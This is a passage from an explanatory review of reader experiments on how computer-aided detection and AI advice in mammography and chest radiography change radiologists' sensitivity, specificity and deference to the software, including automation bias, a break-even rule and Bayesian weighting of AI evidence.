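The adenoma detection rate is a crude measure of benefit. A colonoscopy counts once, whether the doctor finds a single 3-millimetre adenoma or a large one and four others. The 5-point gain could therefore consist entirely of tiny growths, few of which would ever become cancer. Most of the additional finds probably are small, because large growths are harder to overlook without the software. The rate could also hide a benefit, because finding a large adenoma in someone whose small one was also found does not change it.

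The adenoma detection rate also leaves out false alarms. A doctor who removes every doubtful bump will find more adenomas and raise the rate, but will also remove more harmless tissue. Without a count of that tissue, there is no way to tell whether the device helped doctors distinguish adenomas from harmless tissue or only lowered their threshold for removing it. The older mammography software raised the same question.

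Harm to the doctors' attention would be hard to see in these figures too, because the total could rise even if they overlooked some growths while watching for boxes. The best clue is the result for sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are easy to miss and can also turn into cancer. The device did not help doctors find more of them. Doctors might have found fewer than before if they had been relying on the boxes instead of searching for themselves, but the study did not report a decline.

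An editorial published with the study warned that trainees who learn with the software might never develop the skill of spotting growths unaided, and that nobody would notice until someone took the device away. The study could not have tested this because the doctors had the device throughout. The editorial also noted that the study did not look at whether patients later developed cancer. A large European trial is now measuring the effect on bowel cancer cases and deaths.

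## Reader experiments with marks from older mammography software

Most of the studies so far counted all cancers together, so better detection of cancers the software marked could hide worse detection of those it missed. Experiments with test sets can separate the two effects, because the researchers know in advance where each cancer is and whether the software marked it. The most thorough of these experiments were done in Britain, beginning with a large trial in which CAD seemed to make no difference. Another group of researchers then spent years working out why.

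### Fifty readers and no average effect

Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005), in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, tested ImageChecker on 50 readers in the National Health Service's breast screening programme. Thirty were radiologists, five were breast clinicians and 15 were radiographers, who normally take the X-rays but had also trained to read them. Each reader examined the same 180 cases twice, once with the software's marks and once without, in random order and at least a week apart. Sixty of the cases were cancers, including 20 interval cancers that a panel could see, with hindsight, on the mammogram that had been cleared.

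The marks were on a paper printout, and readers were told to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the printout. The researchers found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity with CAD.

Taylor's group then tested readers on 120 new cases chosen to give the software a better chance of helping. The cases included 44 cancers that a reader had previously missed, and the selection favoured cancers that the software had marked. Among 35 readers, sensitivity rose from 78 to 81 percent with CAD and specificity rose from 86 to 87 percent, but neither change was quite statistically significant. The confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 0.3 percentage points to a gain of 6.4, so CAD may have helped a little on these cases.

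A group at City University London, which included specialists in software reliability, obtained the data from the first trial. The group doubted that readers had simply ignored the marks, though the trial could be read that way.

### A test set full of the software's misses

Reliability engineers want to know how often one part of a system fails when another has already failed, which here meant how often a reader misses a cancer that the software has also missed. Taylor's trial included only about 15 cancers that the software had missed, so the City group built a new test set with more of them. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes the results.

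The new set had 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, which the manufacturer supplied from its own collection. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly. In another 11 it had marked only other parts of the image, and in the remaining 9 it had marked nothing. The researchers otherwise kept the set as similar as they could to the sets in Taylor's trial, so that readers would not notice how much worse the software was doing.

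Twenty readers from Taylor's trial read the new set with CAD and caught only 52 percent of the cancers. The researchers could not tell whether the marks had misled the readers or the cancers were very hard to see, so they added an unplanned comparison. Nineteen other readers examined the same cases without the marks and caught 68 percent.

| Correct decisions | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
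| 9 unmarked cancers | 21% | 46% |
| 11 wrongly marked cancers | 53% | 66% |
| 10 correctly marked cancers | 81% | 90% |
| 18 normal cases without marks | 94% | 88% |
| 12 normal cases with false marks | 92% | 87% |

The gap between readers with and without CAD was widest for the nine cancers that CAD did not mark. At least 18 of the 20 readers with CAD cleared each of seven of these cancers, and all 20 cleared two of them. Of the 19 readers without CAD, six recalled one of those two cancers and four recalled the other.

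Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see. Six experienced readers from the group without CAD reviewed all 30 again, knowing where each one was, and the researchers then classed six as probably invisible on a mammogram. CAD had left four of these unmarked and marked the other two wrongly. Excluding all six, sensitivity was 61 percent with CAD and 73 percent without it. For unmarked cancers alone, it was 33 percent with CAD and 54 percent without it, a gap smaller than before the exclusion but still large. But that comparison is based on only five cancers, and another five might have given a quite different result.

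### Was it the marks or the readers?

The researchers did not randomly assign readers to the two groups, because they designed the second experiment only after seeing the results of the first. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. The groups might also have differed in how readily they recalled patients.

The table gives some reason to suspect this. Readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every row, including women with correctly marked cancers and healthy women with false marks. Misleading marks should not produce that pattern, because correct marks should lead readers to recall more women with cancer and false marks more healthy women.

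By a rough calculation, general strictness could account for about half of the 25-point gap between the groups on unmarked cancers. If the readers with CAD had been equally stricter about every kind of case, the groups would have differed by the same amount in every row on the bell-curve scale used for d′. They actually differed by 0.28 to 0.40 in four rows and by 0.71 for unmarked cancers. If the readers with CAD had been stricter by about 0.35 throughout, they would have caught about 33 percent of the unmarked cancers. They caught 21 percent, while the other group caught 46 percent. With the probably invisible cancers left out, general strictness could account for about two-thirds of the 21-point gap.

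The software could still be responsible, because having CAD might itself have made readers stricter. But the 25 points are better treated as an upper estimate of the harm from absent marks than as a measurement of it.

Half of the cases in the test set were cancers, far more than in ordinary screening. Both groups read the same cases, so this cannot explain the difference between them, but the effect may be a different size in a clinic. Readers had also learned in Taylor's trial that the software caught most cancers, and nobody told them that it would do much worse this time. Few seem to have noticed the change. Of the ten who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, eight thought the new set had no more cancers than the earlier ones, and five found the marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

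### What an absent mark tells a reader

Alberdi's group offered two explanations for the missed cancers. Readers might search an image less thoroughly when the software has marked nothing on it, and so never notice the cancer. Or they might notice something ambiguous but decide it is harmless because the software has not marked it. More careful searching would prevent only the first kind of error.

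Direct observation supports the second explanation. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) describes sessions in which readers thought aloud as they worked. Some readers cited the absence of a mark as evidence for clearing a woman. Others used a mark to settle a doubt. One of them would have "let it go" without the mark but decided on a recall. The researchers found no evidence in these studies that readers searched less, but their methods were poorly suited to detecting reduced searching, which recordings of eye movements can show better.

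The device's label warned readers not to drop a suspicion because the software had left it unmarked. A handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, describes how a reader could follow this instruction and still miss more cancers. Readers who know they will see the software's marks may provisionally clear a borderline case they would otherwise have recalled, expecting the software to catch any mistake. If it marks nothing, the provisional decision stands. These readers never change a recall to a clearance, but having the software makes them require stronger suspicion before they recall a case.

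A reader can reasonably be reassured by the absence of marks. In Taylor's trial, the software left about a fifth of the normal cases unmarked but only 7 or 8 percent of the cancers, so the absence of marks cut the odds of cancer by more than half. Even in the loaded set, where the software left 18 of 30 normal cases and nine of 30 cancers unmarked, the absence of marks halved the odds. Suppose a reader recalls any woman whose chance of cancer seems to be above 4 percent and puts one woman's chance at 6 percent. Halving the odds lowers her chance to about 3 percent, so the reader clears her.

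The absence of marks often reassured readers correctly, too. In Taylor's trial, readers wrongly recalled 15.5 percent of the normal cases that CAD left unmarked when they read without it, and 9.7 percent when they read with it. This was one of the clearest benefits in the data, although the manufacturer had not designed the software for this purpose.

Cancers that are hard for readers to detect also tend to be hard for the software. Without CAD, readers in Taylor's trial missed 14 percent of the cancers that the software marked correctly and 57 percent of those it did not. Because the software is much more likely to leave a subtle cancer unmarked than an obvious one, an absent mark is weaker evidence that a doubtful case is normal than the software's overall record suggests. A reader who gives every absent mark the same weight will be too reassured when the decision is difficult.

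### Opposite effects inside one average

With this in mind, the City group looked again at Taylor's trial, which had the advantage that the same readers had examined the same cases with and without CAD. Their 2005 paper gives separate counts for cancers that the software marked correctly and for the rest:

| Cancers missed by the 50 readers | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 45 correctly marked cancers | 314 (14.0%) | 279 (12.4%) |
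| 15 other cancers | 427 (57.1%) | 445 (59.4%) |
| All 60 cancers | 741 (24.7%) | 724 (24.2%) |

If readers had recalled every correctly marked cancer and otherwise read as before, they would have avoided 314 misses, and sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 percentage points. Warren Burhenne's group had made the same kind of estimate when ImageChecker was new. In practice, the readers made 35 fewer misses on the correctly marked cancers and 18 more on the other cancers, so sensitivity rose by about half a percentage point.

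Neither change was significant on its own. The evidence that the two changes differ comes from cases where a reader gave different answers with and without CAD. For correctly marked cancers, readers were right only with CAD 147 times and right only without it 113 times. For the other cancers, they were right only with CAD 73 times and right only without it 89 times. Many of these differences were probably ordinary inconsistency, since readers often disagree with themselves on a second reading. A test of whether these proportions depended on the software being right gave a p-value of 0.027. But the test treated every decision as independent when they all came from the same 50 readers and 60 cancers, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies.

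Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) found the same pattern in *CAD in mammography*, a more detailed analysis of the paper forms on which readers had drawn their findings. They left out 14 cancers that every reader had recalled both times. In the remaining 45 cases, an expert had identified 82 signs of cancer, and the software had correctly marked 48. With CAD, readers were 2.0 percentage points more likely to judge a correctly marked sign suspicious and 3.7 points less likely to judge any of the others suspicious. Across all 82 signs, the likelihood fell by 0.4 points, which was not significant.

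Readers were also 4.9 points more likely to call a harmless area suspicious when the software marked it. These results show that readers did not ignore the marks, and suggest that they used them to help judge things they had already seen as well as to find things they had overlooked. According to Barnes, a radiologist who heard the group present this work at a conference said that raising a reader's suspicion "is exactly what CAD is for."

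The forms also showed that 13.5 percent of the recalls of women with these cancers were for the wrong spot. The reader had judged something harmless to be the most suspicious area and had not identified the cancer. Further tests might still find it, but they might also focus on the wrong place, even the wrong breast. These recalls were equally common with and without CAD, so they do not bias the comparison, but they can make readers in test sets look better at finding cancer than they are.

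### Did CAD hurt the best readers?

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, used the same trial to ask whether the effect of CAD depended on the reader's ability and how hard the cancer was to detect. Using readings made without CAD, they measured difficulty as the share of readers who missed a cancer, and ability as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A reader who recalled women at random would score 0 for ability, and a perfect reader would score 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

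The researchers then fitted one regression model to the readings with CAD and another to the readings without it. Each estimated how likely a reader of a given ability was to recall a cancer of a given difficulty. A stepwise procedure kept a term, such as ability multiplied by difficulty, only if it improved the fit enough to justify the added complexity. The researchers then subtracted one model's estimates from the other's to map where CAD appeared to help or harm.

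Based on the map, the researchers divided the readers at an ability of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5. This gave six highly discriminating readers and 44 others, and 15 difficult cancers and 45 easier ones. They then compared the actual decisions in these groups. With CAD, the 44 other readers' sensitivity on the easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six highly discriminating readers' sensitivity on the difficult cancers fell by 14.5 percentage points (3.4 to 25.7).

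Povyakalo and colleagues rightly call their analysis exploratory. They drew the dividing lines where the data already showed a contrast, so the difference between the groups is probably exaggerated, and the confidence intervals do not account for this. The loss is also based on few decisions. Without CAD, the six readers made 89 recorded decisions about the difficult cancers and got 36 right, so a fall of 14.5 percentage points means about 13 more misses. The gain for the other 44 readers means roughly 32 fewer misses.

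Regression to the mean may account for part of the loss, because the six readers were those who scored highest without CAD, and some of them had probably been lucky. The researchers thought this was not a serious problem because readers' ability scores were not significantly correlated with their sensitivity, but this is a weak argument because the correlation was close to significant (p = 0.08). In the 2008 analysis, the group had avoided this bias by scoring readers on all their readings, with and without CAD, and had still found that the most able 10 to 20 percent did worse with CAD on moderately difficult signs of cancer. Both analyses used the same trial, so the result needs to be confirmed in an independent trial.

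It is also unclear whether misleading or absent marks caused the loss. The software correctly marked only four of the 15 difficult cancers, compared with 37 of the 45 easier ones, which fits that explanation. But when the researchers analyzed correctly marked cancers separately from the rest, they found no significant effect on the best readers for either set of cancers.

The general idea is plausible, because an aid that fails on difficult cases can make a skilled reader miss cancers that a weaker reader would probably have missed anyway. The handbook chapter cites a study of spelling and grammar checkers by Galletta and colleagues, in which errors that the software missed harmed the work of skilled writers more than that of less skilled ones.

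### American experiments that agree and disagree

An American experiment led by Stephen Taplin at Group Health, a health system in Seattle, provides better evidence that readers neglect unmarked cancers. Nineteen radiologists read the same 341 mammograms with and without CAD, in sessions six months apart, so differences between groups of readers could not explain the result. About a third of the women remained free of cancer for two years, a third developed cancer within the first year, and a third developed it in the second.

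Overall, sensitivity for cancers that appeared within a year changed little, from 63.2 percent without CAD to 62 percent with it. For cancers that the software marked, sensitivity was 82.7 percent without CAD and 83.1 percent with it. For cancers it did not mark, sensitivity fell from 37.4 to 30.1 percent with CAD, according to Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*. The difference between marked and unmarked cancers was statistically significant, and the pattern was similar for cancers diagnosed in the second year.

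Specificity rose from 72 to 75 percent, according to HealthDay (2006). The radiologists raised fewer false alarms but missed more unmarked cancers, as one would expect if the absence of a mark reassured them. Taplin thought they might have been deferring to the software against its makers' advice, and said that "it is hard to ignore the technology". The loss of 7 points is much smaller than the 25 points in the British comparison, and probably closer to the true effect.

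In an experiment described in the handbook chapter, Zheng and colleagues had seven radiologists read mammograms under five conditions, one without marks and four with marks that the researchers had altered to include more or fewer errors. When the marks were less accurate, the radiologists missed more of the cancers in unmarked areas. The group was small, but because the researchers controlled the marks, the result is good evidence that the marks caused the misses.

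Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of computer-aided detection systems on radiologist accuracy with digital mammography*, found almost no effect. Fourteen radiologists read 300 digital mammograms with one commercial system, and 15 read a different 300 with another. Half the cases in each set were cancers. The average AUC was 0.71 without CAD and 0.72 with it for both systems, and neither difference was significant.

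*CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance* (Yee, 2014) describes a study in which each radiologist rated a case without CAD and then rated it again after seeing the marks. Like the earlier studies with this design, it would not have revealed the effects of a hasty first look. It could detect a radiologist abandoning a suspicion after seeing no mark, but this cannot have happened often, because radiologists left their rating unchanged in about 98 percent of cases. They may have been less willing to change an opinion they had just recorded. If so, requiring readers to record a rating before seeing the marks would protect against false reassurance but also make the marks less useful.

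Much of the possible benefit went unused. One system marked 75 percent of the cancers, but the radiologists using it recalled only 51 percent, so on average they cleared at least 24 percent of the cancers despite a correct mark. But eight of the 29 radiologists improved significantly, more than chance would usually produce. They were not the less experienced ones, so a clinic could not have picked them out by years of practice.

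### The break-even rule

These results show why an aid that marks most cancers can still fail to help. Let c be the share of cancers that the software marks correctly. Let g be the gain in sensitivity on those cancers, and l the loss on the rest, whether unmarked or wrongly marked. Then:

change in sensitivity = c × g − (1 − c) × l

CAD increases the number of cancers found only if c × g is greater than (1 − c) × l, where c is the share of cancers the software marks correctly, g is the increase in the share of those cancers that readers find, and l is the decrease for the other cancers. Suppose l is 0.25, as for unmarked cancers in the loaded set. If the software correctly marks 900 of 1,000 cancers, readers find 25 fewer of the other 100. They must then find more than 25 extra cancers among the 900, so g must exceed 0.028. If the software correctly marks only 700, readers find 75 fewer of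 the other 300, and g must exceed 0.107.

The loss of 0.25 is probably too high, so smaller values are worth trying. In the loaded set, the average loss was about 15 points across all visible cancers without a correct mark, and in Taplin's experiment the loss was about 7 points.

| Cancers correctly marked | Gain needed if the loss is 25 points | If it is 15 points | If it is 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
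| 90% | 2.8 points | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |
| 80% | 6.3 points | 3.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 70% | 10.7 points | 6.4 points | 3.0 points |
| 50% | 25.0 points | 15.0 points | 7.0 points |

Even the smaller figures are hard to meet, because the actual gains were so small. In Taplin's experiment, readers gained 0.4 points on marked cancers and lost 7.3 on unmarked ones, so the software would have had to mark about 95 percent of cancers to break even. In Taylor's trial, it correctly marked 75 percent, and readers gained 1.6 points on those and lost 2.3 on the others. Across all cancers, that is a gain of 1.2 points and a loss of 0.6, which puts CAD slightly ahead. When individual signs of cancer are counted instead, the gain was 1.2 points and the loss 1.5, which puts it slightly behind. Because the gain and loss are so close, a modest change in the mix of cancers could turn a small benefit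 into a small harm. Lehman's 107 radiologists had lower sensitivity when they used CAD, which would be consistent with such a harm, though those data had other weaknesses.

The rule doesn't count false alarms, so software can pass it just by making readers recall more women. This is roughly what happened in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, where the software marked only 16 of the 31 interval cancers but all 19 radiologists recalled more women.

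The values of g and l also change as the software improves. When it misses fewer cancers, readers have more reason to trust the absence of a mark, so the loss on each cancer it does miss may grow. That larger loss need not cancel the benefit of better software. If raising c from 0.7 to 0.9 doubled the loss from 25 to 50 points, the gain needed to offset it would still fall from 10.7 to 5.6 points. But each remaining miss would be more dangerous for the woman concerned, because her reader would be less likely to catch the cancer.

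The possible gain is also limited. In Taylor's trial, readers without CAD already recalled 86 percent of the cancers that the software marked correctly, so even perfect use of the marks could have raised that figure by only 14 percentage points. Marking more of the cancers that readers easily find would raise c but help them little more. The handbook chapter therefore recommends tuning the software to the kinds of cancer that readers tend to miss, even if its overall accuracy does not improve.

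## Reader experiments with wrong advice from newer AI

Many newer systems give an overall assessment of the mammogram, such as a score or a category, instead of only marking suspicious areas. Researchers can change this assessment without altering the image, so they can introduce errors and count how often readers follow them.

### Twelve wrong ratings out of forty

Several of these experiments use BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting mammograms. Categories 1 and 2 mean that nothing looks worrying, 4 and 5 mean that the radiologist suspects cancer, and 3 falls in between.

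*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen it themselves. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

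| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With correct suggestions, the three groups of radiologists did about equally well. With wrong ones, even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

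The experiment doesn't show how much of the 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists was harm from wrong advice because, as Diagnostic Imaging noted, the researchers did not measure how the radiologists did without AI. If the inexperienced group would have rated half of the mammograms correctly on their own, correct advice raised their accuracy by 30 points and wrong advice lowered it by 30. If they would have rated only 30 percent correctly, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by just 10 points, and correct advice accounted for the other 50 points of the gap. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to classify than the rest.

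The score also requires the exact category. A radiologist who chooses 5 instead of 4 is wrong on this measure but would still send the woman for further tests. So the experiment provides strong evidence that a verdict sways radiologists, but little evidence about how many cancers they would miss because of it.

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, similarly found that 92 radiologists tended to follow AI suggestions, right or wrong. This held whatever explanation came with the suggestions and whatever the researchers had told the radiologists about AI beforehand. The radiologists rated both breasts on 15 mammograms and had to click a button to see a suggestion. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong, six by one category and two by two categories. Every group had access to the suggestions, so this experiment also lacked an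 unaided comparison.

### Real errors, with an unaided reading

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, made the missing comparison using a commercial system's real errors. Ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without the software, then read the same cases with it six weeks later. The researchers chose a set of cases in which the software had made many errors, missing 14 of the 40 cancers and falsely marking 14 of the 20 healthy women.

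On the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without the software to 39 percent with it. A typical reader caught 10 of them unaided and 5 or 6 with the software. This 32-point loss is larger than the 25-point loss in the older British experiment on unmarked cancers, and this time the same people read the same images with and without the software.

More surprisingly, readers using the software recalled fewer of the 14 healthy women it had falsely marked, raising median specificity for this group from 21 to 39 percent. Readers who simply followed the marks would have recalled more. The most likely explanation is the software's suspicion scores. It showed a mark whenever the score reached 10 out of 100, and a low score may have reassured readers about something that had worried them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance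 on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious on it when unaided, but only two did with the software.

Readers may also have been stricter in general the second time. They all read without the software first, so any other change between the two rounds would look like an effect of AI. The drop in false alarms is a shift of about 0.53 on the bell-curve scale used for d′. If readers had become that much stricter about every image, their sensitivity on the missed cancers would have fallen from 71 to about 51 percent. The lack of marks on those cancers would then explain only 12 of the 32 points. The calculation is rough, since it relies on medians from ten readers with 14 cases each, but it suggests that 32 points overestimates the effect of absent marks alone.

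AI support can still help readers overall despite a loss that large. By the break-even rule, if software correctly marks 90 percent of cancers and readers lose 32 points on the rest, a gain of 3.6 points on the marked ones makes up for it. In Taib's set the software caught 65 percent, because the researchers had deliberately included cases where it failed. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), another mammography experiment, found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support than without it.

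### An anchor or reasonable trust?

A reader who sees the AI's "category 4" before viewing the mammogram might lower the rating only to 3, even if they would have chosen 2 from the image alone. That could be anchoring or reasonable trust in a system that is usually right.

Dratsch's radiologists had reason to trust the AI. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for learning from a run of successes, the chance that an eleventh suggestion is correct after ten correct ones is 11/12, or 92 percent. Even a perfectly rational person who gives weight to such a source will make mistakes when it is wrong. Poor accuracy on the wrong suggestions therefore doesn't prove that the radiologists trusted the system too much. If their accuracy rates held across the 40 later mammograms, the inexperienced group rated about 62 percent correctly overall, compared with the 70 percent they would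 have scored by copying every suggestion.

An experiment could separate anchoring from trust by varying whether readers see the AI's verdict before or after the image. A reasonable reader would reach the same conclusion either way, because the information is the same, but an anchored reader would move further towards a verdict that came first. Researchers could also vary what they tell readers about the system's accuracy. Reasonable readers would follow a system they were told is right 95 percent of the time much more than one they were told is right 60 percent of the time, whereas anchoring should shift ratings about equally in both cases. The purest test would be to show readers a number they know to be random, because any effect on their ratings would have to be anchoring.

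An experiment in Milan, led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane, came close to testing whether it matters if readers see the AI's rating before or after making their own. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists rated 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly moved 30 percent of the AI's ratings by one category. The radiologists went along with the wrong rating in 65 of 180 readings (36.1 percent) when they saw it first, and switched to it in 61 of 180 (33.9 percent) when they had already made their own.

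If anchoring were the main cause, those figures should be far apart. They differ by about 2 points, but chance could easily shift that gap by 10 in either direction, so a moderate anchoring effect is still possible. The two counts also aren't quite equivalent, because a radiologist who would have chosen the wrong category anyway may count as following the AI when its rating comes first, but can't count as switching when it comes second. That would make the effect of order look bigger than it is.

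Pesapane's group call the switches anchoring too, which is confusing because the radiologists in those readings gave their own answers first. "Deferring to advice" is a better description. This also happens outside breast imaging. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment unrelated to screening, people answered before and after seeing the AI's output. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong.

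The Milan results should be interpreted cautiously because the study had only six radiologists, half of the mammograms showed cancer, and the AI was wrong far more often than a clinic would tolerate. Still, they give little support to the idea that wrong advice makes readers less accurate mainly because it comes first.

### Readers also follow colleagues

The term automation bias suggests that machines have a special influence on people. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* by comparing advice from AI with advice from radiologists. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. These readers saw boxes that either the AI or one of five other radiologists had drawn around suspicious areas. For half of the cases, the researchers told them whether the first reader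 was the AI or a radiologist.

When the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of overturning it if it came from the AI rather than a colleague. Telling them who had read first raised the rate of corrections from 13.6 to 19.1 percent. This suggests that radiologists defer more to colleagues than to software.

But the AI's errors may have been easier to spot. Most of the difference came from its false alarms, some of which marked large, harmless calcium deposits. Second readers dismissed 29 of 46 boxes around such deposits, compared with 9 of 42 around harmless masses. The AI also raised more false alarms than the radiologists, so the final decisions were less accurate after an AI reading (80.8 percent correct) than after a human one (85.0 percent), despite the extra scrutiny.

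The second readers had more trouble with omissions than with false alarms. Across both kinds of first reader, they overturned 193 of 394 false alarms but found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed. Missed cancers are often hard to see, so this difference doesn't prove that the lack of a box misled anyone. It is consistent with Taib's finding that readers can dismiss a false mark but often fail to make up for a missing one.

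### How far a reader should move

The most detailed test of whether people give AI too much or too little weight used chest X-rays taken for diagnosis rather than screening. Doctors usually order these X-rays to investigate a problem, abnormalities are far more common than in breast screening, and the radiologist considers many possible conditions. The size of any effect may therefore be quite different in screening, though radiologists could make the same reasoning errors there.

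For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The radiologists estimated the probability that each patient had each condition. They sometimes had only the X-ray and sometimes also had the AI's probability, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers treated the average opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer.

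The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78 percent of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of the AI's and radiologists' assessments would have reached 0.88. Seeing the AI's probability brought the radiologists' own estimates about 18 percent closer to it but did not improve their accuracy on average. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4 percent.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal's group compared the radiologists with someone who reasons by Bayes' rule, the mathematical rule for updating a belief on new evidence:

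odds after seeing the AI = likelihood ratio × odds before

The likelihood ratio is how much more often the AI gives that probability to patients with the condition than to patients without it. For the rule to work, the comparison must be among patients who look the same to the radiologist. The researchers then allowed for people who give the evidence too much or too little weight:

log(odds after) = b × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds before)

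An ideal reasoner would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence and their own view. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for their own view, so they gave the AI much too little weight.

That error alone could not have made them less accurate, because someone who moves in the right direction but not far enough still benefits a little. They became less accurate because they also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

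Suppose a condition affects 10 percent of patients. A radiologist sees a hazy patch, puts the chance at 50 percent, and then learns that the AI's figure is 40 percent. Among patients in general, 40 percent is strong evidence for the condition, enough to multiply the odds by 6. But the AI's figure is high mostly because of the hazy patch, which the radiologist has already taken into account. Among patients with a patch like this, 40 percent might be a rather low figure, and so be slight evidence against the condition. Say that it multiplies the odds by 0.7:

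- an ideal reasoner goes from 50 percent down to 41 percent
- someone who treats the AI as an independent witness, and gives it full weight, goes up to 86 percent
- someone who makes the same mistake with the weights that Agarwal's group found goes up to 61 percent

The last of these people ends up further from the AI's probability than before seeing it. The real radiologists showed the same pattern. When the AI's probability was between 20 and 60 percent, their estimates rose on average, although ideal reasoning would have lowered them.

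Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what the AI's evidence should have done to the radiologist's estimate, compared with what it would have done if it were independent:

| Correct response to the AI's evidence | Share of readings | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Move in the same direction, at least as far | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Move in the same direction, but less far | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
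| Move in the opposite direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

Weighting each change by its share gives an average of about +0.2 points, which is why AI seemed to make no difference overall. It helped when it gave a condition a very low probability, and did harm when the probability it gave was intermediate or when the radiologist was already confident that nothing was wrong.

The explanation is less certain than the result because the researchers did not register the analysis behind it in advance, and that analysis assumes that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture everything relevant the radiologist saw. But the finding that assistance made estimates worse when the AI gave middling probabilities comes directly from the experiment and is enough to rule out the possibility that the radiologists reasoned ideally.

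Underweighting the AI is compatible with the experiments in which radiologists followed wrong advice, because giving any weight to a fallible source does harm when that source is wrong. Telling readers to trust the software less might spare them some of its errors, but they would also lose some of its help when it is right.

### Which radiologists gain

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, used data on 140 radiologists from the same chest X-ray project. The effect of AI ranged from a 1.3-point increase in a radiologist's average error to a 1.4-point decrease. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and having used AI before did not predict who would benefit, but the effect did depend on how far off the AI's predictions were.

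Readers' skill without AI did not predict how much they benefited from it either. When Yu's group measured skill and benefit on the same cases, each extra point of unaided error appeared to add about 0.3 points of benefit, but regression to the mean could have produced this pattern. When the group used separate cases, no significant relationship remained. This strengthens the doubts about the older British finding that CAD hurt the best readers.

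Brancato, Magni and colleagues (2025) found in *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading* that AI raised sensitivity particularly among the weaker radiologists. If they used the same readings to identify the weaker radiologists and to measure the gain, some of that difference could be the same artefact.

Experience seems to offer some protection against wrong advice. It did in Dratsch's experiment, and in Milan the two least experienced radiologists followed 41.7 percent of the wrong ratings that came first, compared with 30.0 percent for the two most experienced. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, which again is not screening. On scans with a false AI finding, inexperienced readers gave an all-clear in 63 percent of readings without the AI and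 23 percent with it. Very experienced readers gave an all-clear in 63 percent of readings both with and without the AI.

These findings are consistent with Yu's result, because Yu measured the combined effect of correct and incorrect advice. Radiologists who are less likely to follow AI lose less accuracy from its errors but also gain less from its correct advice, so experience can change both effects and leave the total about the same.

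How well radiologists judge their own accuracy may be a better predictor. Agarwal and colleagues cite Daniel Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), a reanalysis of the radiologist data, as evidence that those who judge it more realistically gain more from AI. That makes sense, since deciding when to defer to the AI depends on knowing when one is likely to be wrong.

### People and AI in other tasks

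*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged well beyond medicine, and the participants included doctors, students and online workers. The paper expressed each effect in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared.

| Comparison | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
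|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone did better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI alone did better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The first row shows that people usually did better with AI than without it. The second row shows that they did not do as well as the AI would have done alone. People often quote the second row as proof that AI and humans work badly together, but it doesn't mean that AI made people worse.

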